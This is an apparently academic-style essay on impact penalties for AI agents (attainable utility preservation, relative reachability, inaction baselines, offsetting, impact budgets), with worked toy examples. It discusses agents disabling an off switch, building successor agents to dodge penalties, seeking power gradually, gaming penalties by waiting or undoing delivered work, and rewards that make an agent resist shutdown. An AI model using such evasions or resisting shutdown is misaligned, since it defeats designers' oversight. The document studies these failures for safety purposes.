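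This is the only one of the four changes that deals with power counted in advance. It penalizes the agent by about λ for every step by which the agent shortens its fastest route to the prize, so splitting the walk into smaller stages or taking a slower route doesn't reduce the total penalty. But the size of the prize still cancels out. The penalty for reaching a factory 100 steps away is 100λ, the same as for a paperclip 100 steps away if the paperclip is the best thing the agent could get. The penalty for a prize one step away is only λ, however much power it brings.

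The fourth change drops the penalty for decreases, which gives the final formula:

$$\lambda\,\frac{\max\big(\mathbb{E}[V_R(s')] - \mathbb{E}[V_R(s'')],\; 0\big)}{V_R(s) - Q_R(s,\varnothing)}$$

Turner argued that an agent behaving modestly will often reduce its best possible reward, and shouldn't be penalized for doing so. He noted that removing this penalty also lets the agent use up one-off opportunities without penalty. The lake is such an opportunity, since every unit taken lowers what the agent can still attain. The agent can therefore empty it without penalty, in small steps or large ones.

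In a richer world, this last change also exempts some modest work from the penalty. If a factory lies to the east and the agent goes west to fetch a paperclip, it moves away from its best option and incurs no penalty. But the change can also reduce the penalty for seeking a second dangerous source of power. Suppose another factory, worth 90% as much, lies 100 steps to the west. The agent incurs no penalty for the first 53 steps toward it, because the eastern factory still determines its attainable utility, and a penalty of about λ for each of the remaining 47 (own derivation). The agent therefore gains most of the power for less than half the penalty.

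Turner considered the baseline action the one remaining arbitrary choice. He thought even a randomly selected action would work, provided it didn't systematically help the agent gain attainable utility. If it did, the baseline would include those gains, and the agent would no longer be penalized for matching them.

### The off switch before and after

Turner tried the final formula on Correction, a small grid world he and his colleagues had built around the same off switch. The agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching a goal cell, but it can't get there before the shutdown unless it disables the switch. The best outcome is therefore for the agent to accept shutdown and not reach the goal.

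Before the revisions, the agent with a one-step comparison disabled the switch at any weight up to 1. Its only substantial penalty was the λ for finishing, which also stops the agent in the crate world at weights above 1. With the final formula, the one-step agent disabled the switch only at weights up to 0.125. This formula no longer penalizes the agent for finishing, but it does penalize it for following its best plan until then. A threshold of one eighth is about what one would expect if the plan contained eight steps penalized by roughly λ each (own inference).

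The revisions therefore let designers use a weight one-eighth as large and still have the agent accept shutdown. Turner and colleagues' planning agent, which keeps the random goals and compares futures up to nine steps ahead, also leaves the switch alone at its default weight of 0.67, so the one-step comparison isn't the only alternative. Correction can't test whether the final formula still allows useful work, because the desired behaviour there is to do nothing useful. Turner listed that question as open for richer environments.

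### The dispute over the agent's own reward

Krakovna did not endorse using the agent's own reward. She thought it set the task reward and the penalty directly against each other, so that the agent would either do nothing or optimize its reward, depending on the weight. In the walk to the prize, for example, the agent goes all the way if the prize is worth more than about 100λ to it, and otherwise stays where it is. She wanted an environment in which an agent could put a strawberry on a plate without taking over the world, put it there while taking over the world, or do nothing. The formula would have to produce the first behaviour at some weight, instead of switching between the other two.

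Her other main objection was that the revised penalty can't prevent side effects even in principle. Suppose an AI designs new viruses in a laboratory and lets one escape. If the resulting pandemic doesn't improve the AI's ability to design viruses, the AI receives no penalty for causing it, but it does receive one for reading a biology textbook. If the penalty uses random goals instead, designers can avoid this problem by penalizing losses in the AI's ability to achieve them. The unpenalized emptying of the lake is a milder case of the same problem.

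Turner replied that he was focused on power-seeking. He saw it as the main danger, since a sufficiently intelligent system might avoid breaking vases simply because it knows that people would punish it. He argued that random goals don't prevent power-seeking either, because the agent could build something that holds all the auxiliary attainable utilities constant while it gains power. He agreed that using the agent's own reward was "wildly inappropriate" for ordinary side effects. Krakovna was not convinced that power-seeking would be the main route to disaster, since pandemics, accidental nuclear war and extreme climate change can happen without anyone taking over the world.

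Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, showed from the formula that in a deterministic world, an agent following its best plan incurs a penalty of λ/γ on every step for as long as it can do better than doing nothing. The total grows without limit, so he concluded that the agent could never follow the best plan forever, whatever the task. However, he did not discount the penalties. If they are discounted like the rewards, they total about 1,000λ at a discount factor of 0.999, and a large enough reward can outweigh them (own arithmetic). This weakens his conclusion about what the agent will do, but not his objection that the penalty is the same whether or not the plan gains power.

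He then tried a constant divisor, in a world that doesn't change when the agent does nothing. If none of the agent's actions is worse than doing nothing, the agent is in effect penalized in each state in proportion to $V_R$, the reward still attainable from that state. Slicing doesn't reduce this penalty, because it depends on the power the agent holds at each moment and not on the steps by which it got there. But Shah thought that the result had little to do with measuring power, and that it resembled satisficing, where an agent settles for a good enough outcome, or quantilization, where it picks at random from its better options instead of always choosing the best. He preferred those methods because they are simpler.

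Shah attributed the value of AUP to its random goals. An agent pursuing its own goal isn't acting optimally for the random ones, so its attainable utilities for them change as it acts, and those changes track power fairly well. If the measure uses the agent's own reward instead, a perfect planner in a predictable world never learns anything that would change its prospects, so the measure shows no gain in power. Turner replied that people would still say an agent had gained power if it acquired a great deal of money, even if it had foreseen every step.

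Turner had also summed up his aim as optimizing an objective without becoming more able to optimize it. Shah said he didn't know what this meant. Turner gave the example of a factory manager who has to make many paperclips this month but must not increase production capacity or upgrade the machines. Shah asked whether repairing broken machines would count, or making the workers stay longer, or finding a better source of steel. Such improvements are gradual, and designing a penalty to stop them from accumulating into dangerous power requires deciding where ordinary competence ends. Turner called Shah's questions good and left them for later work. Elsewhere in the discussion, he conceded that Shah and others had given good arguments that his preliminary equations did not work as well as one would like.

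The revisions also let an agent avoid the penalty by building a successor. In Armstrong's example, this takes many steps. If the successor is finished on time, its program makes it restrain its builder for one turn and then maximize $R$. If it is finished a turn late, it maximizes $R$ immediately. Building and pausing are therefore equally good for $R$ on every step, so no step incurs a penalty, and once the successor exists, the builder can stay idle forever. *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* makes the general point that an agent can evade a penalty on what it could do by restricting its own future actions. Turner basically agreed.

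By the time of his interview on AXRP, Turner was less excited about impact penalties for very advanced AI, partly because he expected competing firms to keep raising the limit on impact a little further, even if designers could set that limit reliably.

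## Measuring from the starting point, and the incentive to undo one's own work

Turner's four revisions all kept a baseline that moves with the agent at every step. With a fixed baseline, whether the starting state or inaction from the start, a change the agent makes counts against it for as long as the change lasts. This limits how far small steps can add up, but it also gives the agent a reason to undo its own work, including work its designers wanted.

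### Every past change stays on the bill

In the lake example, where each unit of water earns 1 and the penalty weight is 0.5, the starting-state baseline left the agent with a single unit, taken on the last step. Suppose that $m$ charges are still to come, counting the one for the present step. A unit taken now and never returned costs $\beta m$, so taking it pays only if

$$r > \beta m$$

At a weight of 0.5, this holds only on the last step. At 0.05, it holds on the last 19 steps, so the agent takes 19 units. At 0.02, it takes 49. An agent that can take one unit per step and can't put any back therefore takes at most about $r/\beta$ units, even from a far larger lake (own derivation, without discounting). Under the stepwise baseline, the agent emptied the lake at every weight below 1.

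Smaller steps don't help the agent either, because the penalty depends on how much water is missing and not on how it went missing. The devices that made small draws cheap under the stepwise baseline lose most of their effect (own arithmetic):

- A free allowance of one unit covers the first missing unit. It no longer covers one unit of every draw.
- A squared penalty for an empty lake is 10,000β per step, whether the agent emptied it in one draw or a thousand.
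- An estimate rounded to whole units misses a first draw of 0.4, but after the second draw 0.8 units are missing, which rounds to 1.

A fixed baseline is less effective at limiting power that the agent could foresee from the start. In the walk to a prize 100 steps away, the agent's attainable utility was already 0.905 of the prize's value before it moved. Holding the prize raises attainable utility by about 0.105 of that starting value. The penalty for this increase now applies on every step instead of once, and totals about 105λ at a discount factor of 0.999 (own arithmetic). But the size of the prize still cancels out, so the penalty is the same for a paperclip and a factory.

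### When undoing pays

An agent that pays for a change on every step can stop paying by reversing it. Let $\delta$ be the amount by which undoing lowers the deviation, $m$ the number of charges still to come, $c$ the cost of undoing in time or energy, and $L$ any reward the agent loses by undoing. If all the charges are equal and later ones count as much as earlier ones, undoing pays when

$$\beta \cdot \delta \cdot m > c + L$$

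Suppose the agent has just delivered a unit of lake water, with 20 charges to come at a weight of 0.5. Pumping the unit back saves 0.5 × 1 × 20 = 10. The agent has already collected the reward of 1 for the delivery, so that reward doesn't affect the decision. Even if a customer refund made $L$ equal to 1 and pumping reduced the reward by another 1, undoing the delivery would leave the agent 8 better off. With a discount factor of 0.99, the 20 charges are equivalent to about 18.2 immediate ones, and the saving falls from 10 to 9.1 (own arithmetic).

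A planning agent anticipates this. If it takes a unit with 21 charges to come and leaves it with the customer, it earns 1 and loses 10.5 in penalties. If it takes the unit and pumps it back on the next step, it earns 1 and loses only 0.5. At this stage, the agent takes water only because it intends to return it. When pumping back is free, the best plan over a hundred steps is to repeat this cycle, making 50 deliveries and 49 recoveries for a total of 25 (own derivation). The drift stays tiny, since the lake is never more than one unit below full, but nearly all the customers lose their water. More generally, such a cycle yields a net gain whenever $r > \beta + c$.

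The agent need not have planned to undo the change when it made it. It may have made the change by accident, before the designers added the penalty, or because its model of the consequences was wrong at the time. The inequality is the same in each case because it doesn't depend on why the change happened.

An agent has more reason to undo an effect early if the effect grows. In the pond where the number of fish doubles each season, removing one fish leaves a gap of 2 at the end of the first season, 4 at the end of the second and 8 at the end of the third, compared with the same pond left untouched. Putting back two fish after one season closes the gap and avoids 12β in later penalties. If the agent waits another season, it has to put back four fish and avoids only 8β (own arithmetic).

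### Waiting until the end

The limit of about $r/\beta$ units depended on a slow pump. If the agent can pump any amount in one step, it can leave the lake alone for 99 steps and empty it on the last. The 100 missing units are then penalized only once, so the agent receives a penalty of 50 and a reward of 100. If it emptied the lake on the first step, the penalty would apply at every step and total 5,000. A fixed baseline can therefore lead to the same empty lake and the same total penalty as the stepwise baseline, with all the damage done in the final step (own arithmetic).

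The end of the episode matters because the penalties stop there while the lake stays empty. The 2020 method of Krakovna and colleagues uses a weighting that would correct this. Their agent receives a bonus for keeping possible future tasks achievable, multiplied by 1 in the final state and by $1-\gamma$ in every earlier state. At a discount factor of 0.99, the final state therefore counts a hundred times as much as any other.

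Applied to the lake, this raises the last charge from 0.5 to 50 per missing unit. Emptying the lake at the end would cost 5,000. In fact, the agent no longer gains anything by waiting. A unit taken $n$ steps before the end and kept costs

$$50\,\big[(1-\gamma)(1 + \gamma + \dots + \gamma^{n-1}) + \gamma^n\big] = 50$$

seen from the step on which the agent takes it, whatever $n$ is (own derivation). But a constant price per unit brings back the all-or-nothing choice of the stepwise baseline. If a unit earns less than 50, the agent keeps none, and if it earns more, the agent empties the lake. The heavier final charge also strengthens the incentive to undo, because the agent now saves 50 for every unit it returns just before the end.

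### Vase, Sushi and Box

Krakovna and colleagues tested for both undoing and interference in the 2019 revision of their paper on relative reachability. They combined the three baselines with three deviation measures: relative reachability, attainable utility and unreachability. Unreachability is the crude measure that penalizes only how hard it is to get back to the baseline state. They also varied whether reachability was discounted and whether the measure counted all changes or only losses.

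The agents were tabular Q-learners, which keep a table of estimated values for each action in each state and update it by trial and error. Each agent trained for 10,000 episodes. It chose its actions at random at first, and the share of random actions fell steadily to zero over the first 9,000 episodes. The agent had a perfect model of what would happen if it did nothing. The researchers measured performance with a score the agent never saw, based on whether it did the task the way the designers wanted. They scaled the score so that 1 is the best result and 0 is the undesired behaviour. They tried eight penalty weights from 0.1 to 300, kept the one with the best average performance over the last 100 episodes, and averaged the results over 20 random seeds.

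In the vase environment, a conveyor belt carries a vase towards its end, where the vase will break. The agent gets a reward of 50 for taking the vase off the belt, and moving does not reduce its reward. The episode lasts 20 steps. The desired behaviour is to save the vase and then leave it alone. An agent without any penalty scored 0.98.

With the initial-inaction baseline, five of the eight versions of the measures made the agent take the vase off the belt, collect the reward and put the vase back, because an intact vase kept adding to the penalty. Two versions avoided this offsetting: undiscounted unreachability, and undiscounted relative reachability that counts only losses. They don't penalize taking the vase off the belt, because the agent can reverse it, so there is nothing to offset. The eighth version, discounted attainable utility that counts only losses, avoided offsetting some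 of the time, probably because the learning had not converged. Every version passed with the stepwise baseline.

The offsetting condition explains why tuning the weight couldn't fix the failing versions. Once the agent has its 50, it gives up nothing by undoing, so $c$ and $L$ are both zero. Any positive weight then makes undoing worthwhile (own inference).

Every version also passed with the starting-state baseline. The vase was whole at the start, so letting it break would move the world away from the baseline and add to the penalty. This result is specific to tasks that consist of preserving something. Where nothing changes by itself, doing nothing from the start leaves the world as it was, so the initial-inaction baseline and the starting-state baseline are the same. If the agent had earned its reward for moving a vase from a shelf to a table in a still room, the vase would be on the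 shelf in both baselines, and both would reward the agent for carrying it back (own inference). The two baselines are also the same for the lake, because it doesn't refill.

**Sushi.** The belt now carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person, who eats it at the end. The agent earns 50 for reaching a goal square, which ends the episode. It can get there in the same number of steps whether or not it knocks the sushi off the belt. An agent without a penalty scored 0.8, since it had no reason either to avoid the sushi or to touch it.

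With the starting-state baseline, relative reachability and attainable utility both scored 0. Once the person has eaten the sushi, the agent can no longer reach any state that contains it or earn any reward that depends on it. Both measures penalize that loss, so the agent took the sushi off the belt. Unreachability didn't cause this, but only because the agent can't get back to the starting state whatever it does, so the penalty is always at its maximum and doesn't affect the agent's choices. With the other two baselines, all the measures came close to the best score.

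In the Box grid world, the shorter route to the goal pushes a crate irreversibly into a corner. Reaching the goal earns 50 points, and each move loses 1. With every baseline, the agent took the slightly longer route under relative reachability and attainable utility, and the shorter one under unreachability. Nothing in Box moves by itself, so the starting-state and initial-inaction baselines coincide. Offsetting still can't appear there, because the episode ends as soon as the agent collects its reward, leaving no further penalties to avoid (own inference). The same is true of Sushi, and the agent had time to undo its work only in Vase.

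| | Starting-state baseline | Initial-inaction baseline | Stepwise baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vase | No offsetting | Offsetting under most measures | No offsetting |
| Sushi | Interference, except with unreachability | No interference | No interference |
| Box | Unsafe only with unreachability | Same as starting state | Unsafe only with unreachability |

### How interference arises

Interference follows from the same inequality as offsetting. The agent compares the penalty it would avoid with what it would lose by acting, and a starting-state baseline penalizes it even for changes it didn't cause. Turner and colleagues note that the moving hands of a clock can count as such a change. The robot in the crate yard could reduce its penalty by returning its own crates or by blocking the worker, and the penalty gives it no reason to prefer either.

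In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues turned this into a test. They remove the task reward, so that the agent is scored only on impact, and check whether it would still follow the default course, such as doing nothing. If another policy scores higher from the starting state, the measure creates an incentive to interfere.

They illustrate the test with a world of two states. By default, the world moves from the first state to the second and can't come back, but the agent is able to hold it in the first. The agent earns a bonus for keeping possible future tasks achievable, and each task consists of reaching one of the two states. Holding the world back keeps both tasks open. The agent interferes unless the task that needs the first state is very unlikely, specifically unless

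$$F(0) \le (1-\gamma)\,F(1)$$

where $F(0)$ and $F(1)$ are the probabilities of the two tasks. At a discount factor of 0.99, the second task would have to be at least a hundred times as likely as the first (own arithmetic).

The fix is to use a baseline that follows the default course from the start. The agent then gets full credit as long as it does at least as well on each future task as an idle agent would. Krakovna and colleagues prove that this removes the incentive to interfere when the world is deterministic. In the Sushi environment, an agent with the future-task bonus but no baseline interfered in every episode, while an agent with the baseline never did. When the bonus was estimated by a neural network rather than calculated exactly, the agent averaged 0.64 interferences per episode without the baseline and 0.05 with it.

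Random events complicate this fix. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a person who walks into a room and, one time in ten, knocks over a vase. If the baseline averages over the possible outcomes, the reachability of an intact vase in the baseline is 0.9. When the person is about to knock the vase over, the agent therefore faces a loss of 0.9 and has a reason to step in (own arithmetic). Krakovna and colleagues would rather compare the agent's world with one where the agent does nothing and random events turn out the same way, so that the vase falls in both. They leave open how to do this outside a simulation.

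### Should an agent ever undo what it did?

In 2018, Turner listed requirements for impact measures. One was that a measure must not encourage offsetting, in which an agent artificially lowers its impact by making the world more like it was, or more like it would have been. Turner and colleagues give the example that a robotic factory assistant shouldn't build a car and then take it apart. Turner also worried about offsetting in advance. An agent could build a machine that saves the vase and puts it back at the press of one button, so that the plan contains no later act of undoing to penalize.

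Part of his argument is that people can't safely switch the agent off halfway through a plan that has a low impact only once it is complete. Suppose the agent plans to empty the lake and refill it one step later. Under the stepwise baseline with a weight of 0.5, emptying the lake brings an immediate penalty of 50. Under a fixed baseline with a weight of 0.005, the penalty is 0.5 for each step the lake is empty, which at a discount factor of 0.99 adds up to the same 50 if the loss is permanent. If someone switches the agent off between the two steps, the lake stays empty, but the agent has received only a hundredth of the stepwise penalty (own arithmetic).

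Daniel Filan, the AI safety researcher who hosts AXRP, objected in the comments on Turner's 2018 essay that attainable utility preservation treats building a nuclear reactor and then adding its safety features very differently from adding the same features first. He argued that some safe plans have dangerous beginnings. For example, a driver on a motorway who stopped all action at almost any moment would crash, yet driving competently is not a high-impact plan. He was also concerned about errors. An agent may discover that something it thought was harmless will do great damage unless it acts now. Its machinery may fail, or it may have done something unsafe while it was still learning.

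Turner answered that a low-impact agent should choose plans that are low-impact in every part as well as in total, and that such plans usually exist. For example, the agent can put the safety features in place first. If the agent makes a mistake, people can switch it off and repair the damage themselves. He thought an agent that made its own repairs would have to judge which changes deserved repair, and that an impact measure relying on those judgments would fail whenever they were wrong.

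Filan's point about accidents holds up better against this reply than his point about the reactor. A designer can ask for plans that are safe at every stage, but accidents aren't planned, and people may be too slow to repair them. But the penalty for a change depends only on the state of the world, so an agent that lowers its penalty by 10 when it corrects its errors will also lower it by 10 when it takes back what it was asked to deliver.

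They also disagreed about disasters the agent didn't cause. Filan pointed out that Turner's agent wouldn't even warn people of a natural disaster if the warning would change the outcome. Turner thought averting a disaster was high-impact and not the job of a low-impact agent. A starting-state baseline would have the agent stop a flood, but for the same reason it takes the sushi from the diner, which is to keep things as they were at the start (own inference).

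### The open door

The clearest case for letting an agent undo things is the open door example, which Krakovna and colleagues introduced in 2020. An agent going to the shop must use a step to close the door behind it, or the wind will break a vase inside. Under the stepwise baseline with rollouts, the agent has no reason to close the door, because it already received the penalty for breaking the vase when it opened the door.

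The initial-inaction baseline compares the outcome with a house that the agent never left, where the vase is whole. The agent can therefore still avoid the penalty by closing the door. In the offsetting condition, $c$ is the one-step delay and $L$ is zero, since a closed door doesn't interfere with the shopping.

Krakovna gives a second example, with higher stakes. An agent has to drive a car to the far end of a straight road, and once the car has accelerated, it keeps its speed unless the agent brakes. A pedestrian is crossing at a red light. Under the stepwise baseline, the agent is penalized for the predicted collision when it accelerates, whether or not it later brakes. From then on, hitting the pedestrian is the default outcome, and braking may count as a deviation from it. Under the initial-inaction baseline, the agent has a reason to stop.

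For Krakovna and colleagues, whether the agent should undo an effect depends on whether the effect is part of the task. Opening the door is only a means of getting to the shop, and nobody wants the draught, so the agent should close the door afterwards. Taking the vase off the belt is the purpose of the other task, so the agent should not put it back. Neither baseline distinguishes these cases, because the stepwise baseline removes the incentive to undo either effect and the initial-inaction baseline encourages undoing both.

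### Letting the task reward protect the result

They propose allowing all offsetting and using the task reward to protect what the task achieved. Designers can't list everything the agent should leave alone, but they should be able to describe what it should accomplish. So the agent gets a reward of 1 on every step on which the vase is whole, instead of a single reward for taking it off the belt. Putting the vase back would now end the rewards, which raises $L$.

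They mention rewarding states with the vase off the belt as an alternative, but this seems riskier. An agent could smash the vase on the floor, keep that reward, and bring the world closer to the baseline, in which the vase is broken (own inference). The reward has to describe the result that people care about, not just an intermediate step towards it.

In the lake, the proposal replaces the single reward of 1 with a reward of $\rho$ per step for every unit that a customer still has. Returning a unit with $m$ penalties still to come avoids $0.5m$ in penalties and forfeits $\rho m$ in rewards. The agent therefore gains nothing by undoing a delivery if $\rho$ is at least 0.5, however many steps remain. But if $\rho$ is above 0.5, the reward for each delivered unit exceeds the penalty for its absence from the lake on every step, so the agent empties the lake as fast as it can and the penalty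 no longer limits drift (own derivation).

Lindner and colleagues made this objection in general terms in 2021. The state that follows a completed task can have harmful side effects, and a reward high enough to stop the agent from leaving that state may be high enough to make it pursue the state regardless of the harm. In the lake example, the designers can avoid this problem if they know how much water people need. If they reward only the first 20 units that customers hold, the agent delivers 20, leaves them delivered and takes no more. However, the designers have to work out the number 20 without any help from the impact penalty.

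Many tasks also have no finished state that could keep earning reward. Lindner and colleagues point out that agents often collect reward at various moments during an episode. For example, a cleaning robot may do useful work all day in a building where people keep dirtying the floors, but little of that work is visible by evening.

Their remaining objection is that an agent that keeps earning reward after its task is done has a reason to avoid being switched off. If the agent in Vase saves the vase on step 5 of 20 and earns 1 for each later step with the vase intact, it would lose 15 by being shut down right after saving it (own arithmetic). Under the original reward, it would have had nothing left to earn at that point. For an agent that may also gain power gradually, a lasting incentive to stay switched on is a serious drawback to weigh against saving a vase.

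### Taking the water back or refilling the lake

Lindner and colleagues conclude that offsetting is unsolved and that the field needs a new baseline that prevents the agent from undoing the results of its task but lets it repair side effects. In the lake example, after delivering a unit, the agent could pump the customer's water back, which undoes the task, or top up the lake from a nearby spring, which repairs a side effect. A deviation measure based only on the lake's level can't distinguish these actions, because both reduce the penalty by 10.

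The agent will choose whichever option reduces its reward less. Suppose that recovering the customer's water subtracts 1 from its reward and pumping from the spring subtracts 3, with 20 penalties still to come. The table compares the agent's gain from each option, first with only the single reward on delivery, and then with an extra 0.2 per step for as long as the customer has the water (own arithmetic).

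| | Charges saved | Cost | Gain without the extra payment | Gain with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take back the customer's water | 10 | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| Refill the lake from the spring | 10 | 3 | 7 | 7 |

An extra reward of 0.2 is enough to change the agent's choice, although it is well below the 0.5 per step at which undoing the task is no longer worthwhile. So the task reward doesn't always have to outweigh the impact penalty. Where a separate repair is possible, the reward only has to make undoing the task a worse option than the repair. This weakens the objection that a reward that protects the task must also encourage the agent to ignore side effects. But the repair must not cause new damage. If the impact measure also covers the spring, moving water from the spring to the lake just moves the shortfall to the spring.

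Lindner and colleagues sketch another way to separate the two, using a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to their effects. For a task with a definite goal state, the consequences of the task are everything the goal state causes. The agent would have to leave those alone but could offset everything else. In Vase, the goal is to have the vase off the belt, and the vase stays whole as a consequence, so the agent may not undo that. In the example of the open door, the goal is to be at the shop. The vase at home would break because of the open door, not because the agent reached the shop, so the agent may prevent it.

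The rule works poorly when achieving the goal itself causes harm. If the delivered water overflows the customer's tank and floods a neighbour's cellar, the flood is a consequence of the delivery, so the agent would have to leave it alone (own inference). Lindner and colleagues also leave open how to extend the idea to tasks without a goal state, where a continuing reward was also hard to define.

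A designer can't distinguish the flooded cellar from the full tank without knowing which one people want. Turner had hoped to keep such knowledge out of the measure, so that a mistake about human values couldn't also disable the safeguard against that mistake. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, Krakovna said that it is probably impossible for an impact measure to be both useful and independent of human values.

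## Limits on the total, and other baselines

Several designs try to limit drift, as a fixed baseline does, without giving the agent a reason to undo its work. Some restrict the total impact the agent may accumulate, and others change the comparison state.

### Turner's impact budget

In *Towards a New Impact Measure*, the reference action of making one paperclip also sets the agent's budget. Turner imagines a device that makes the paperclip on a signal from the agent, using a tiny amount of energy. The resulting change in attainable utility is the impact unit $I$. The designers choose a number $N$, and the agent then scores a plan as

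$$u - \sum_t \frac{p_t}{N \cdot I}$$

where $u$ is how well the plan does the task, on a scale from 0 to 1, and $p_t$ is how far action $t$ shifts attainable utility. If the penalties add up to more than $N$ units, the plan scores below 0. Doing nothing never scores below 0, so the agent won't choose the plan. This is the earlier limit on drift, the extra reward divided by the penalty weight. Designers can set it in advance here because the reward can't exceed 1.

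An agent could loosen its budget by making the unit larger, for example by fitting the paperclip device with a bigger motor. Turner therefore gives a prohibitive penalty to any action that the agent expects to raise the unit. He also suggests using the smallest nonzero impact among 50 similar actions as the unit, in case making a paperclip has an unusually large effect. If the unit is ever zero, the agent stops acting and the designers can take it offline.

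In the lake example, let the unit of impact be the impact of drawing one unit of water, and let $N$ be 20. Each unit drawn then incurs a penalty of 0.05. If the full task is to deliver 15 units, each earns a reward of about 0.067, which exceeds the penalty, so the agent delivers all 15. If the full task is 30 units, each earns only about 0.033, so the agent delivers none, even though the designers would have accepted 20 (own arithmetic). The budget therefore limits how much the agent takes but doesn't ensure that it uses its allowance.

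An agent can't regain budget it has used, because the total is a sum of absolute values and no later action can lower it. Returning a unit of water to the lake adds another 0.05, so an agent that has filled its order has no reason to return the water. However, repairing an accidental spill also uses up budget.

### Penalty permanence and epochs

A budget works only if the agent keeps count of the penalties it has already incurred. Turner's basic formula evaluates only future plans, so it leaves out past penalties. He describes a button that brings some task utility and a penalty. The agent would never plan to press it more than five times, but it makes a new plan after each press. If it keeps being unlucky, it can therefore go on pressing indefinitely, stopping only when its model of the world changes enough.

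Suppose a button is broken, but an agent expects each press to finish a task worth 1, at a penalty of 0.1. An agent that counts only future penalties compares 1 with 0.1 every time, so it keeps pressing. An agent that also counts past penalties has accumulated 0.9 after nine failed presses. A tenth press would bring the total to 1, which equals the task's value and leaves no net gain (own arithmetic).

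Turner calls his fix penalty permanence. The agent adds its past penalties to the penalty for any plan that involves further action, while the penalty for doing nothing stays at zero. Without this rule, the lake agent could fill one order of 15 units after another, with a penalty of 0.75 each, until the lake was empty. Under penalty permanence, a second order would raise the total penalty to 1.5, so the agent declines it.

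But the count restarts with each epoch, the long period within which Turner's agent plans. The lake agent can fill one order of 15 units per epoch, and it empties the lake during the seventh, without planning to, because it ignores everything after the current epoch. People have more than 600 years to respond if an epoch lasts a century, but only a week if it lasts a day (own arithmetic).

Turner suggests that designers could discourage the agent from waiting until late in an epoch by committing to shut down any agent that does nothing for a long time and then starts acting again. He leaves open how far to trust this approach.

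### A lifetime budget on a winding road

Designers could drop the epochs and give the agent a single impact budget for its lifetime. The agent could then no longer get around the limit by spreading its impact across epochs, but routine work would use up the budget, as in the example of the car on the winding road. A stepwise baseline with inaction rollouts compares each small steering correction with the crash that would follow if the agent did nothing, so it penalizes the agent for preventing the crash.

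If each correction incurs a penalty of 0.01 and the lifetime budget is 10, the budget runs out after 1,000 corrections, or about 33 minutes of driving at one correction every two seconds. From then on, steering counts against the agent, but letting the car leave the road doesn't. An agent that foresees this might pull over in time, but only if its task reward gives it a reason to avoid the crash. A budget of 1,000 would last for 100,000 corrections, but the agent could also use all of it on something destructive (own arithmetic).

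In the comments on *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, Krakovna calls this a general problem with inaction rollouts that needs fixing. The initial-inaction baseline doesn't repeatedly penalize such corrections. She adds that this difference gives an agent a reason to delegate. If the agent builds a second agent to drive and then does nothing, its penalty for the rest of the trip is effectively what it would have been under the initial-inaction baseline. If building the driver adds a penalty of 2, delegating lowers the agent's total penalty by 8 over 1,000 corrections (own arithmetic).

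The same comparison can also make the penalty too low. Krakovna and colleagues point out that the agent would incur no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the coffee would also spill in the crash. Harmless steering can therefore use up a stepwise budget while real side effects go unpenalized.

### Raising the budget from a low value

Nobody knows in advance what $N$ should be. In *Towards a New Impact Measure*, Turner proposes to start with a very small budget and raise it slowly, stopping as soon as the agent is useful, because designers can't tell which new plans a larger budget permits until they try it. He expects an agent with bad goals to do the best it can with the small budget rather than behave well while waiting for a larger one, because it has no reason to cooperate with later versions of itself. He accepts his colleague Abram Demski's objection that the scheme invites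 greedy people to keep raising $N$.

The impacts of the trials can also add up. Suppose designers test budgets of 1, 2, 3 and so on units in the same lake, and the agent uses each budget in full. After 13 trials it has taken 91 units, and the fourteenth empties the lake, although no single trial allowed more than 14 (own arithmetic). To prevent this, the designers have to restore the lake between trials or count all the trials together.

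Turner later compared two ways of using an impact level $R$, which corresponds to $N \cdot I$ in the budget:

- Under a limit, the agent chooses the highest-scoring plan whose total impact is at most $R$.
- Under a trade-off, it maximizes utility minus impact divided by $R$.

The budget formula is a trade-off between utility and impact. In the lake example, a limit works better. With an order for 30 units and a limit of 20, the agent delivers 20, whereas under the trade-off it delivered none. But Turner favoured the trade-off mainly because it tends to keep catastrophic plans unattractive for longer as designers raise $R$. For example, a reasonable plan might have utility 0.5 and impact 1, and a catastrophic one utility 0.6 and impact 10. Under a limit, the agent switches to the catastrophic plan as soon as $R$ reaches 10, however small the gain in utility. Under the trade-off, it switches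 only when $R$ passes 90, because the extra 0.1 of utility has to outweigh 9 extra units of impact (own arithmetic).

He also calculated the margin for error in setting $R$. Suppose utility runs from 0 to 1, a reasonable plan scores at least 0.3 more than doing nothing, and every catastrophe has at least ten times that plan's impact. If the reasonable plan has impact 1, it beats doing nothing once $R$ exceeds about 3.3. A catastrophe can gain at most 1, so it can't beat doing nothing until $R$ exceeds 10. Once the reasonable plan becomes attractive, designers can therefore triple $R$ before they risk a catastrophe, provided they started with $R$ low enough, for example at the impact of one paperclip.

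Slicing can use up that margin, because the tenfold ratio has to hold for the route to catastrophe with the lowest total penalty. Under the later AUP formula, whose divisor grows with the agent's power, a thousandfold gain in power counted as 999 in one jump and about 7 in small steps. Designers who measured only the jump would overestimate the margin by a factor of more than a hundred. The 2018 unit can't grow, so it doesn't have this problem (own inference).

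### Penalizing the finished plan

A penalty on the finished plan alone does not depend on how the agent divides its work into steps. Turner objects that such a penalty is dynamically inconsistent, and the robot that lifts a crate to reach a box illustrates this. At the start, the robot plans to take the box and put the crate back, which leaves the crate's position unchanged. Once it holds the box, it plans again. If it compares outcomes with the current scene, where the crate is out of place, putting the crate back counts as a change, so the robot leaves the crate where it is (own inference).

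Replanning also makes slicing possible again. An agent with a limit of 20 units per plan takes 20, makes a new plan measured from the lake's lowered level, and takes 20 more. The designers can prevent this by keeping the original baseline, but with a fixed baseline the agent again benefits from pumping the water back just before the final check.

Krakovna describes a variant in the discussion of Flo's summary for the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research. At the start of an episode, the designers pick a random number of steps, simulate the agent's policy and the do-nothing policy for that many steps, and compare the two resulting states. This needs a complete model of the environment, whereas an inaction rollout only needs predictions of what happens when the agent does nothing.

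Checking at a random time doesn't remove the advantage of waiting. Suppose the check is equally likely to fall on any of 100 steps. An agent that empties the lake on the first step has an expected deviation of 100, compared with 1 for an agent that waits until the last step (own arithmetic).

### Baselines that restart

An initial-inaction baseline can also restart every $k$ steps, as in Naiff and Goel's comparison of whole stretches of behaviour. At $k = 1$ this is the stepwise baseline, and if $k$ is at least the length of the episode, it never restarts.

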